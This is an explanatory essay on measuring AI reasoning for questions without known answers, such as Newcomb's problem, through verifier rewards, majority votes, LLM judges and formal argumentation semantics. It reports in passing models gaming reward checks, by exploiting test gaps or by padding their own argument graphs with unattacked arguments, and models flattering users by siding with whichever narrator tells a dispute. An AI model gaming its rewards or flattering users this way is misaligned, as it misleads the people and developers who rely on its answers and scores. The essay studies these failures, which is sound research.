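# Evaluating AI reasoning on questions without known answers: what formal argumentation can and cannot measure

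## Questions without an answer key, and what a usable signal must do

Researchers usually test an AI system's reasoning on questions with known answers, called the ground truth, and count how many it gets right. This works for arithmetic, programming and much of science, but not for much of philosophy, for decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational), or for many questions about how to make AI systems safe, where nobody knows the correct answers. One alternative is to examine the arguments. Formal argumentation, a branch of logic and computer science, represents arguments and the conflicts between them so that a program can compute which arguments can be accepted. Other projects have experts rate the arguments that language models (AI systems that produce text) write or judge, check a model's answers for consistency, or have two models debate before a judge. Each approach produces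 a signal, a score computed from a model's output that people use to assess or train the model.

### What makes a question conceptual

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if, roughly, nobody can realistically obtain a correct answer to check against, no method for settling it is widely accepted, and people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments.

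An unsolved question is not necessarily conceptual. One of their examples of a question that is *not* conceptual was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In September 2025 nobody knew whether it was true, but mathematicians agreed that a proof would settle it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Joachim Breitner, who built one of the checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that an AI wrote the proof. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.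 These checks settled the question whether or not anyone found the proof illuminating.

Whether a chemical compound can cause cancer is an empirical question. Experts broadly agree on what kind of evidence would count, though the studies may take decades and provoke disagreement.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, is different. A predictor with an excellent record has already put either $1 million or nothing into a closed box. A player may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in only if it expected the player to one-box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. But the contents are already fixed, so whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone.

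Both calculations are correct. Evidential decision theorists choose by the averages, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists count only what the choice can bring about, so they take both boxes. The two sides disagree about which facts matter, so running the experiment or gathering more facts of the same sort wouldn't settle the dispute. Causal decision theorists already accept that one-boxers would leave richer. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, whose imagined two-boxer agrees that it would have been better to be the one-boxing type but denies that this is a reason to one-box now.

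Many real problems mix these kinds of question. For example, proof can settle whether a set of requirements for a voting rule is self-contradictory, but which requirements the rule ought to meet is a conceptual question.

### Training on answers a program can check

Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is called the reward, and for checkable tasks a program supplies it. In the recipe described in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a verifier scores each finished attempt 1 or 0, for instance by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checking, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses in games.

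One common version works roughly as follows. The model writes eight attempts at the same problem. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to the two that end in the right answer and 0 to the other six, so the average reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above that average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over many thousands of problems, ways of reasoning that tend to end in right answers become more common, without anyone having to specify them. The model learns only from differences between rewards, so it learns nothing from a round in which all eight attempts get the same score.

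With this recipe, a model can find solutions that pass the check without being correct, for example by exploiting gaps in a set of software tests. Still, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests, and there is little to game when passing the tests is the actual goal.

Training a model on Newcomb's problem with a verifier requires an entry in the answer key. If someone enters "both boxes", they have settled the question by fiat, and training will favour any reasoning that ends in "both boxes", good or bad. If the entry stays blank, the verifier has no basis for scoring one attempt above another. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses the term "verifiability bottleneck" for the general problem, which is that no verifier exists for the quality that training ought to raise in open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

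This seems to affect what models can do. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, including much of the work on reducing risks from AI. In their 2025 experiments, Cooper and colleagues found that letting models "think" at length before judging a philosophical critique made little difference. Their best guess was that models had been trained to think this way mostly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit didn't carry over. Still, scores on their tests of conceptual reasoning have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

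### Majorities, users and experts

Without an answer key, the simplest possible substitute is the model's own majority vote. A researcher samples 32 answers, treats the most frequent one as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. Suppose a model answers Newcomb's problem with "both boxes" in 20 samples and "one box" in 12. The 20 get the reward, so "both boxes" becomes more common and the next vote is more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that under such a reward the model's probability of giving its initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which a false but popular answer gains vote share each round. Researchers can measure these errors in mathematics by using problems with known answers, but they can't do so for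 Newcomb's problem. In one such audit of mathematics problems, *TRUER* (2026) reports that by the end of training 82% of the remaining reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

Human majorities at least bring in outside opinion, but they can change with how a survey is run. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments that put Newcomb's problem to members of the public. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants one-boxed. In the second, 66.3% of 92 two-boxed, so a reward based on the majority view would have favored the opposite answer. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine gathers its information beforehand, asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and used a different recruitment website. The researchers suspect that the additional comprehension questions mattered most, because they drew attention to what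 happens when the predictor is wrong. Both experiments also excluded more than two thirds of the people they recruited, mostly for failing instructions or comprehension checks, so neither figure is a good estimate of public opinion.

User approval is already widely used as a training signal. Where no program can check an answer, developers commonly train a second model on human preferences and let it supply the reward. But people like to hear that they are right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) measured how often models side with whoever is telling the story in everyday moral disputes, by presenting the same conflict from each party's perspective. Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, sided with the narrator in both versions in 45.3% of cases. Both narrators might well approve, and a reward based on approval would then record two successes when the model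 had in effect contradicted itself. Cooper and colleagues had worried that more heavily trained models would judge arguments worse for this reason. Their ranking didn't support that, since newer and larger models generally did better, but it measured how well models rate critiques, not how they treat a user with a stake in the answer.

The remaining option is to ask an expert, but the majority view depends on which experts are asked. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession in 2020, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the answers down by specialism. Among 1,071 philosophers with a view on Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists, two-boxing led by 73% to 21%. Among 17 specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy at a narrower set of departments, one-boxing led by 41% to 29%. These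 last two groups are small, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figures. The same answer of "both boxes", reached by the same reasoning, agrees with 73% of decision theorists, 39% of philosophers in general and 15% of the participants in the first public experiment.

Perhaps decision theorists are the relevant experts and their opinion should count for most. But they may have entered the field because they found a certain style of argument convincing, and one-boxers can say that the field has made a shared mistake. Deciding between these explanations of the experts' opinion requires examining the arguments. Even a correct verdict would be weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model can reach it through bad reasoning or recall which answer the experts prefer.

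### Scoring the argument instead of the conclusion

The approaches in the following sections all score reasoning in some form and leave the final verdict open. Cooper and colleagues defend this idea with an example. Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob might object that it clashes with common intuitions about sacrificing one person to save several, or that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. It's hard to say whether utilitarianism is true, but much easier to say that both objections are sensible, that the appeal to intuitions is more central, and that the point about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has restricted her claim to finite cases.

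When these researchers rated critiques for the LMCA dataset, those who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct could still largely agree, after discussion, on how strong the critique was. Some disagreements remained, including one over how compelling a particular intuition was. So rating arguments rather than conclusions reduces subjectivity but doesn't remove it.

Another reason to expect arguments to be easier to score is that identifying a specific error in a solution is less demanding than certifying the solution as correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this observation. Philosophers have long worked by finding errors. One proposes a definition, such as that knowledge is justified true belief. Another offers a counterexample, such as someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time.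 The first then repairs the definition, and the process repeats. They can see that the stopped clock is a problem for the definition without knowing the correct one. But a series of successful repairs isn't necessarily progress. When *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had language models repeat this process many times, their definitions grew longer and less natural and began to return to earlier components.

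Some methods that score the reasoning process still need an answer key. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, Abbasloo (2026) has a model answer a question, produce an opposing answer, and then reconcile the two. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5-chat's accuracy fell from 96.4% initially to 56.2% after the reconciliation. The drop indicates how easily a bad argument dislodges a good answer, but calculating it requires knowing the correct answers, so the method as it stands can't be applied to Newcomb's problem.

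### Four tests for a signal

A score for reasoning can go wrong in ways that a mark for a correct answer mostly can't. Four questions are worth asking of any candidate:

1. Does it track the quality of arguments, as opposed to their length, polish or confidence?
2. Does it say anything about the contested point itself?
3. Does it depend on who wrote the arguments down?
4. Does it survive being optimised against?

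Argument quality has no answer key either, so researchers compare the score with careful human judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a language model judge this way on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that people had already rated. The judge saw each pair in both orders. When it picked the same argument both times, it agreed with the human preference in 78.5% of pairs. Agreement was 93.3% where people had strongly preferred one argument and 55.0%, barely better than chance, where they had been nearly indifferent. Most pairs of arguments about a difficult conceptual question would presumably be close calls, so the overall figure may overstate how well the judge would do on such questions.

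A score can measure argument quality well without helping to settle the disputed question. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to the best argument for one-boxing and 0.9 to the best argument for two-boxing. Both ratings may be fair, and they help show whether a model argues competently, but they give no reason to take one box or two. Sometimes the score is even further removed from the original question. *From RLVR to RLSVR* gets around the lack of a verifier by turning an open-ended task into a game with a hidden spy, so that a program can check the players' votes against the spy's real identity. The reward is exact, but it only verifies whether the players identified the spy.

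It matters who wrote the arguments down because someone has to decide where one argument ends and the next begins, which premises to spell out, and which replies to include. If the person recording Alice's case leaves out her restriction to finite amounts of well-being, Bob's objection about infinity goes from nearly irrelevant to serious, even though neither of them has changed their mind. A signal that changes with these choices is partly measuring how the arguments were recorded.

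Withstanding optimisation is the hardest of the four requirements, and a signal can be useful without meeting it. A score that training would make unreliable can still rank existing models, provided developers keep it out of training. A score used as a reward must stay accurate even as training pushes the model towards whatever raises it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried using argument quality as a reward. They had Gemma-4 4B argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature, writing eight answers to each prompt. The same model then compared the answers in pairs for argument quality, and the results became its reward.

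The trained model became more decisive. On ambiguous moral scenarios, its verdict changed with the order of the options in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. It wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less. But it sided with both narrators of the same dispute about as often as before (44.0%), and it accepted users' framing of a problem more readily (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals, the one benchmark in the study with clear right answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. That drop is modest, and these results come from one small model. Yet the judge had not become visibly worse at assessing argument quality. On the human-rated pairs that it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after.

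## Abstract argumentation: computing which arguments stand

In abstract argumentation, a program computes which arguments can reasonably be accepted together, using only a record of which arguments attack which. The program doesn't use the arguments' content, so the method doesn't need a judge to score their quality, who can be wrong. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the theory, and most later work in formal argumentation builds on it.

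Dung starts from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". Two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because the other government doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the reverse is equally true, so neither has the advantage. The first then says that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins because nobody has answered his accusation, even though it may be false.

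### Attack and defence

An abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of attacks, each of which runs from one argument to another. It can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. Dung's theory rests on three definitions:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks a member of the set.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for everything that attacks the argument, some member of the set attacks that attacker.
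- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

An admissible set is roughly a position that someone could hold while having an answer to every objection in the graph.

Newcomb's problem, the choice between one box and two after a predictor has fixed their contents, gives a small example. Suppose that someone has written down four arguments:

- *a*: Take one box, because people who do that end up rich.
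- *b*: Take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed.
- *c*: The choice is evidence of what the predictor did.
- *d*: Evidence about something you cannot affect is no reason to act.

Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, since they recommend incompatible choices. Argument *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. Nothing attacks *d*.

Four arguments can form 16 sets, including the empty set. Eight of these are conflict-free, and five are admissible: the empty set, {*a*}, {*d*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}. The set {*a*, *c*} contains every argument for one-boxing, but it isn't admissible because *d* attacks *c* and neither argument attacks *d*. The set {*b*} isn't admissible either, because *b* attacks *a* back but only *d* attacks *c*.

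An acceptability semantics is a rule for choosing among such sets, and the sets it chooses are called extensions. Dung defined the four standard semantics using the characteristic function, F, which takes a set S of arguments and returns all the arguments that S defends.

| Semantics | Which sets are extensions | Extensions in the Newcomb graph |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Admissible sets that contain every argument they defend, so that F(S) = S | {*d*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *d*} |
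| Grounded | The smallest complete extension (there is always exactly one) | {*d*} |
| Preferred | Admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains (there is always at least one) | {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *d*} |
| Stable | Conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them (there may be none) | {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *d*} |

For a finite graph, the grounded extension can be found by hand:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
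2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument that has only rejected attackers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and mark whatever is left as undecided.

In the Newcomb graph, step 1 accepts *d* and step 2 rejects *c*. The procedure then stops because *a* and *b* attack each other and both are still undecided. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives the same result: F(∅) = {*d*} and F({*d*}) = {*d*}, so {*d*} is the grounded extension.

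When a semantics gives several extensions, an argument is sceptically accepted if it is in all of them and credulously accepted if it is in at least one. Under the preferred semantics, *d* is sceptically accepted, *a* and *b* are only credulously accepted, and *c* is in no extension. All four semantics leave open whether to take one box or two.

The running time of these computations varies a lot. Each round of the grounded procedure either settles at least one more argument or ends the process, so its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Preferred and stable extensions involve choices between arguments, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. For example, a graph made of 20 separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments has just over a million preferred extensions, because either argument can be chosen from each pair.

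It is NP-complete to decide whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension, whether it is in at least one stable extension, and whether a graph has any stable extension. A proposed solution to any of these problems is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Deciding whether an argument is in *every* stable extension is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find. The corresponding question for preferred extensions is thought to be harder (it is Π₂ᵖ-complete), because even checking a counterexample requires showing that no larger admissible set contains it. These are worst-case results, and a modern solver can probably handle a graph with a few dozen arguments easily. For conceptual questions, the difficulty is instead in building an accurate graph.

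### What acceptance means

An accepted argument is defensible relative to a particular graph, but it may still be unsound or have a false conclusion. If a graph contains only the claim that the Moon is made of cheese, every semantics gives one extension, which contains that claim. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) notes that users of these frameworks generally assume that the graph contains all the relevant arguments and attacks. Nobody can know that it does when the question is an open philosophical one.

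The Newcomb graph shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that someone adds a fifth argument:

- *e*: The predictor may have worked by simulating the player exactly. A player who might be the simulation can't assume that the choice has no effect on the box.

Argument *e* attacks *d*, and nothing attacks *e*. The calculation now runs F(∅) = {*e*}, then {*c*, *e*}, then {*a*, *c*, *e*}, where it stops. This set is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension. One-boxing has gone from undecided to accepted under all four semantics, although the original four arguments are unchanged.

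A two-boxer could have added a different argument instead:

- *f*: One-boxers are rich because the predictor put a million in front of them, and not because they chose well.

This attacks *a*. If the graph includes *f* but not *e*, *f* defeats *a* and *d* defeats *c*, which leaves *b* with no undefeated attackers. The grounded extension is then {*b*, *d*, *f*}, and the accepted recommendation is two-boxing. If the graph includes both *e* and *f*, the grounded extension is {*c*, *e*, *f*}, and neither recommendation is accepted. This is consistent, because rejecting an argument for a conclusion is different from rejecting the conclusion. But the player still has to choose, and the graph contains no accepted reason for either choice.

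So the same dispute yields "undecided", "one box", "both boxes" or "neither argument works", depending on which replies somebody wrote down. The effect is starkest in a simple chain, where each new argument attacks the one before. In Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, the rule for such chains is that the first argument is accepted if the total number of arguments is odd and rejected if it is even. Each further reply flips the verdict, however feeble the reply is. (Some later methods give arguments numerical strengths partly to soften this.)

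The result also depends on the direction of the arrows. Argument *b* says that the contents are fixed, and one could reasonably read it as attacking *c* as well as being attacked by it. Adding an arrow from *b* to *c* does not change the extensions of the original four-argument graph. But if *e* is also added, the grounded extension is only {*e*}, and the preferred extensions are {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *e*}. The apparent victory for one-boxing therefore depended on the judgment that *b* does not attack *c*.

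This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use acceptance as a signal. If a model writes its own graph and is rewarded when its conclusion is in the grounded extension, it only has to add an unattacked argument in the right place to earn the reward.

The calculus can more reliably detect an internal flaw in a position. Someone who endorses *a* and *c* and grants that *d* attacks *c*, but has no answer to *d*, holds an inadmissible set. This is a fault whichever choice is right in Newcomb's problem, so finding it requires no opinion on the problem, though it does require agreement on what the arguments and attacks are.

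### When the semantics disagree

Even when people agree on the graph, someone has to choose a semantics. A critic can object that this choice is itself a conceptual question, so the calculus has only moved the difficulty.

The choice between grounded and preferred semantics makes little practical difference in the original Newcomb graph, but it matters once two more arguments are added. Let *g* be "it makes no difference what the player takes", and let *h* be "the player should think carefully before choosing". Arguments *a* and *b* both attack *g*, since each implies that the player's choice matters, and *g* attacks *h*. Under the grounded semantics, *g* and *h* are undecided because *a* and *b* are. Under the preferred semantics, every extension contains either *a* or *b*, and either one defeats *g*, so *h* is in every extension and is sceptically accepted.

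Researchers call this pattern floating reinstatement. An argument is reinstated when something defeats its attacker, and here either of two arguments can do so, though the two cannot both be accepted. Both sides agree that the choice matters, but that may not be enough reason to accept *h*. If the two defenders were witnesses who contradicted each other, at least one would be unreliable, and it wouldn't be obvious that we could trust the point on which they agreed. The philosopher John Horty showed people an example of this kind and found that most were suspicious of the conclusion.

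Cycles with an odd number of arguments cause a different disagreement. Suppose that three witnesses each say that the next one is lying, in a circle. None of them can be in an admissible set. For example, only the second witness can defend the first against the third, but the first has called the second a liar. If all three also contradict another claim, and nothing else bears on it, the preferred semantics leaves that claim undecided, and there is no stable extension.

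A later alternative called CF2 doesn't require accepted arguments to be defended. It works through the graph in the direction of the attacks. Where arguments attack one another in a loop, it considers every conflict-free set of them that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, and for each set it deletes the arguments that the set attacks. In the example, each set contains one witness, and CF2 rejects the further claim whichever witness is accepted.

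One reply to the critic is that the semantics agree more than these cases suggest. Dung proved that a finite graph with no cycles has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. In any graph, every complete extension contains the grounded extension, so every preferred and stable extension does too. A cautious user could report only the arguments in the grounded extension. But two arguments for incompatible conclusions normally attack each other, which creates a cycle, so this approach tends to leave the disputed point undecided unless other arguments in the graph break the tie.

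Another reply is to judge semantics by general principles. Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* proposes minimal requirements for any treatment of reinstatement, one of which is that an argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out. CF2 violates this because, in the circle of witnesses, it accepts a witness whose accuser nobody has refuted. Such principles are better than a collection of examples because they apply to every graph. But someone still has to find them convincing, and Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) point out in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* that the principles still come from the researcher's own intuition about correct reasoning.

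Dung accepted that the correctness of his theory could not be proved, and argued for it partly by applying it to problems whose solutions are defined independently of it. One is the stable marriage problem, in which equal numbers of men and women must be paired so that no man and woman prefer each other to their partners. Dung treats each possible couple as an argument. One couple attacks another if the two share a member who prefers the first. The stable extensions of this graph are exactly the solutions of the problem.

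Dung then allows couples of the same sex and adds three people in a love triangle, where the first loves the second, the second the third, and the third the first. The graph now has no stable extension, but it has a preferred one, which contains only the man and woman who love each other. He concludes that a graph can lack a stable extension without anything being wrong with it. This seems like a good argument for preferring one semantics to another, and it works because everyone already knows what would count as a solution to the marriage problem. We have nothing comparable to check against for Newcomb's problem.

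### Experiments on how people judge arguments

Rahwan and colleagues proposed a third way to choose, by seeing how people evaluate arguments. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public spaces in Dubai and gave them short arguments on everyday subjects. One argument was that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. The next was an objection that the battery was replaced today, so it works. The last was a reply to the objection, that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

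People rated the conclusion of the first argument on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 after that argument alone, 4.0 after the objection, and 5.2 after the reply. The reply reinstated the argument, as all the standard semantics predict, but not completely. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, found the same pattern among the 103 people who completed their survey, with ratings of 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the objection and reply.

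It isn't clear why the recovery is incomplete. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that hearing one objection makes people stop suppressing other objections of their own. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tested a version of this by showing a separate group all three arguments at once, so that no objection came as a surprise, but the average rating was no higher (5.12). A simpler explanation may be that the replies weren't decisive. When Rahwan and colleagues checked their materials on 18 other people, the replies lowered confidence in the objections only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. People who still half believed an objection would presumably remain less confident in the original argument.

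In a second experiment with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared simple and floating reinstatement. Confidence recovered by a similar amount in both groups, which favours the preferred semantics over the grounded one. However, because the sample was so small, not detecting a difference is fairly weak evidence that there is none.

Rahwan and colleagues' participants may also have had different graphs in mind from the intended ones. In a preliminary test reported in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) showed the Dubai arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Rahwan and colleagues had intended most of the attacks to go one way, but only 17% of the students' judgments and 44% of the researchers' matched that intention. Most participants took the attacks to be mutual. If "the battery is new" and "nobody changed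 the battery" attack each other, the original argument about Alex's car is no longer in the grounded extension and is in only some of the preferred extensions. Lower confidence in it would then be roughly consistent with the theory.

Cramer and Guillaume then tested 130 students on arguments where the direction of attack was clearer, such as a later study that corrects the mistakes of an earlier one. Students marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in groups of three to five, and then answered again. In one floating case, two laboratories disagreed about whether a substance was an active or an inactive enzyme, but both contradicted an article that said it wasn't an enzyme. On the arguments where the semantics differ, the final answers agreed with the preferred semantics 100% of the time for this scientific example, 97.5% for one about a calculation tool, and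 67.5% for one based on news reports. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that background knowledge interfered with the news example, as one of its arguments was that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

Twenty-five of the students saw a graph with a three-way cycle. CF2 correctly predicted 56% of the relevant answers, while the grounded and preferred semantics, which agree in this case, predicted 12%. The remaining 32% matched none of the three semantics.

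Cramer and Guillaume (2019) report the follow-up study in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. They tested 61 students on 12 graphs with 60 arguments in total. To keep background knowledge from influencing the answers, the researchers set every argument on an imaginary island, where islanders say where treasure is buried and accuse one another of being untrustworthy. Students also saw a drawing of each graph. The table shows how often each semantics matched the students' final answers in the two studies. The figures for the first study come from the fuller analysis by Guillaume and colleagues.

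| Semantics | 130 students, 3 graphs | 61 students, 12 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 49.2% | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 68.0% | 68.4% |
| CF2 | 72.4% | 75.5% |

The grounded semantics went from clearly the worst of the three to joint best, probably more because of the task than the semantics. In the island study, 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided under the grounded semantics, so a student who always ticked "undecided" would have matched it on 80% of them. Cramer and Guillaume think many students did something like this because the puzzles were hard. Among the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 never gave a coherent answer that differed from the grounded semantics. For the other 27, CF2 was the best predictor, at about 80%.

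The earlier group of students had also drawn the attacks themselves before judging the arguments. CF2 predicted 72.4% of their final answers when Guillaume and colleagues applied it to the graph the researchers had intended, but only 63.6% when they applied it to the graph each student had drawn. The students may have been responding to the content of the arguments rather than working out their answers from the arrows.

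The largest study is also the least favourable to the theory. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) asked 1,048 people in the UK and US to rate the strength of three arguments from 1 to 5. One version began with the claim that it wasn't going to rain, followed by the objection that there were clouds and the reply that these clouds don't produce rain. People complied with simple reinstatement if they rated the third argument at least as high as the first, and the first higher than the second. Between 10.3% and 16.5% of people complied, depending on the group, while random ratings would comply 16% of the time. Showing people the graph made no significant difference.

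This result is weaker evidence against reinstatement than it looks, because people were rating how strong each argument was, not whether to accept it. The first "argument" was also an assertion with no reason given, so someone could sensibly rate it as weak and still conclude, after reading all three, that it wasn't going to rain. In the 2018 study, Cramer and Guillaume told students to accept an argument unless the others gave a reason to reject it, and most judged simple reinstatement as the semantics predict. The experiments therefore give moderate support to the basic idea of reinstatement under those instructions. They give much less guidance on which semantics to choose, since how the semantics rank changes with the graphs and the difficulty of the task.

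Even if cleaner data showed that CF2 reliably predicts what people say, Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues doubt that this would settle which semantics is right, because the semantics are meant to describe how people *should* argue. People are bad at reasoning with probabilities, but hardly anyone takes this as a reason to revise probability theory. A defender of the experiments could answer that probability theory has strong independent support, whereas the choice between semantics rests largely on intuitions. It would be odd to count the intuitions of a few specialists and ignore everyone else's. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues do allow such evidence a weaker role, because they think a good theory of argument should be stated in terms that people find natural and can follow fairly easily, even if they often fail to do so.

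The same uncertainty affects any test of a language model. If a model labels *h* acceptable in the extended Newcomb graph, its answer is wrong under the grounded semantics and right under the preferred semantics. Marking it wrong would penalise the model for using a different defensible norm. Steging and colleagues avoid the problem by using only graphs without cycles, on which the standard semantics all agree. This gives them an exact answer key but excludes the mutual attacks that are typical of conceptual disputes.

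## Structured argumentation: looking inside the arguments

In an abstract argumentation framework, the user specifies by hand which arguments attack which. Structured argumentation derives the attacks from the arguments' content. The user writes down premises and rules of inference, and a program builds every argument these allow and finds the attacks between them. Dung's semantics then apply to the resulting graph. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) gives a full account of ASPIC+, which is probably the most general framework of this kind.

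### Premises, rules and attacks

An ASPIC+ theory contains two kinds of premise and two kinds of rule. Ordinary premises can be attacked, but axioms cannot, because they are certain. Anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule must accept its conclusion. If the rule is defeasible, they must accept the conclusion unless there is a good reason not to. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules one after another, and any part of the tree that is itself an argument is a sub-argument.

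Prakken (2018) gives the example of Peter, a professor of economics, who says that reducing taxes increases productivity. We conclude that it does, because experts are usually right within their own field. An opponent can attack this argument in three ways:

- *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise. For example, Peter never said that.
- *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule. For example, productivity did not rise after the last five tax cuts, so reducing taxes does not increase it.
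- *Undercutting* attacks the inference. For example, Peter advises a party that is campaigning for tax cuts, so his expertise is a poor guide in this case. This leaves open whether he is right.

To challenge the conclusion of a strict rule, an objector has to attack an ordinary premise or an earlier defeasible step, because no one can attack the conclusion directly.

An attack that succeeds is called a defeat. Undercuts always succeed, but undermining and rebutting attacks normally fail if the part of the argument they target is stronger than the attacker. Modgil and Prakken treat undercuts differently because an undercutter is already a reason not to draw the inference, and ranking the inference above it would contradict that reason.

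The strength of an argument depends on a ranking of its rules and ordinary premises, and there is more than one way to compare arguments using that ranking. Suppose that, according to a rumour, Ann promised to attend a meeting, so she should go. But according to her diary she is exhausted, so she should stay at home. The four rules, from weakest to strongest, are to believe rumours, to rest when exhausted, to believe diaries and to keep promises. The last-link principle compares only the final defeasible rules, and keeping promises outranks resting, so Ann should go. The weakest-link principle compares all the rules. In one of the two versions that Modgil and Prakken define, the argument for going loses because it relies on the rule for believing rumours, which is the weakest. They prove that both principles are well behaved, but this doesn't help a user choose between them.

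Assumption-based argumentation, the main alternative, is simpler. Its rules are all strict, and anything uncertain is expressed as an assumption with a stated contrary. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption that the other uses. The undercut against Peter then becomes an attack on the assumption that his expertise is a good guide in this case. Modgil and Prakken note that this approach is a special case of ASPIC+.

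### What the arrows in the Newcomb graph had hidden

In the Newcomb graph, *a* (one-boxers end up rich) and *b* (the contents are already fixed) attacked each other, *c* attacked *b*, and *d* attacked *c*. The table shows one way to rebuild *b*, *c* and *d* in ASPIC+.

| Argument | Premises | Defeasible rule | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | The contents are already fixed. | R1: If the contents are fixed, take both boxes. | Rebuts *a* |
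| *c* | The choice is evidence of what the predictor did. | R2: If the choice is evidence about the contents, R1 does not apply. | Undercuts *b* |
| *d* | The player cannot affect the contents. Evidence about something you cannot affect is no reason to act. | R3: If both premises hold, R2 does not apply. | Undercuts *c* |

The original wording of *c* was only "the choice is evidence of what the predictor did". This contradicts neither the premise nor the conclusion of *b*, so ASPIC+ would have produced no arrow between them. The attack depends on R2, which nobody had written down.

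In the abstract graph, *c* also failed as a whole, even though few two-boxers deny its premise that the choice is evidence. In the rebuilt version, that premise is a sub-argument that nothing attacks, so it is in the grounded extension, and only the step from it fails. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) makes the general point that removing the dependencies between arguments and their sub-arguments can leave the extensions unchanged while losing information about what accepting an argument commits someone to.

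The two schools of decision theory disagree about the second premise of *d*. If an evidential decision theorist adds the denial of that premise as another ordinary premise, the two premises attack each other, and *d* is no longer in the grounded extension unless someone ranks its premise higher. Ranking the premises would settle the calculation, but the schools disagree about which should rank higher.

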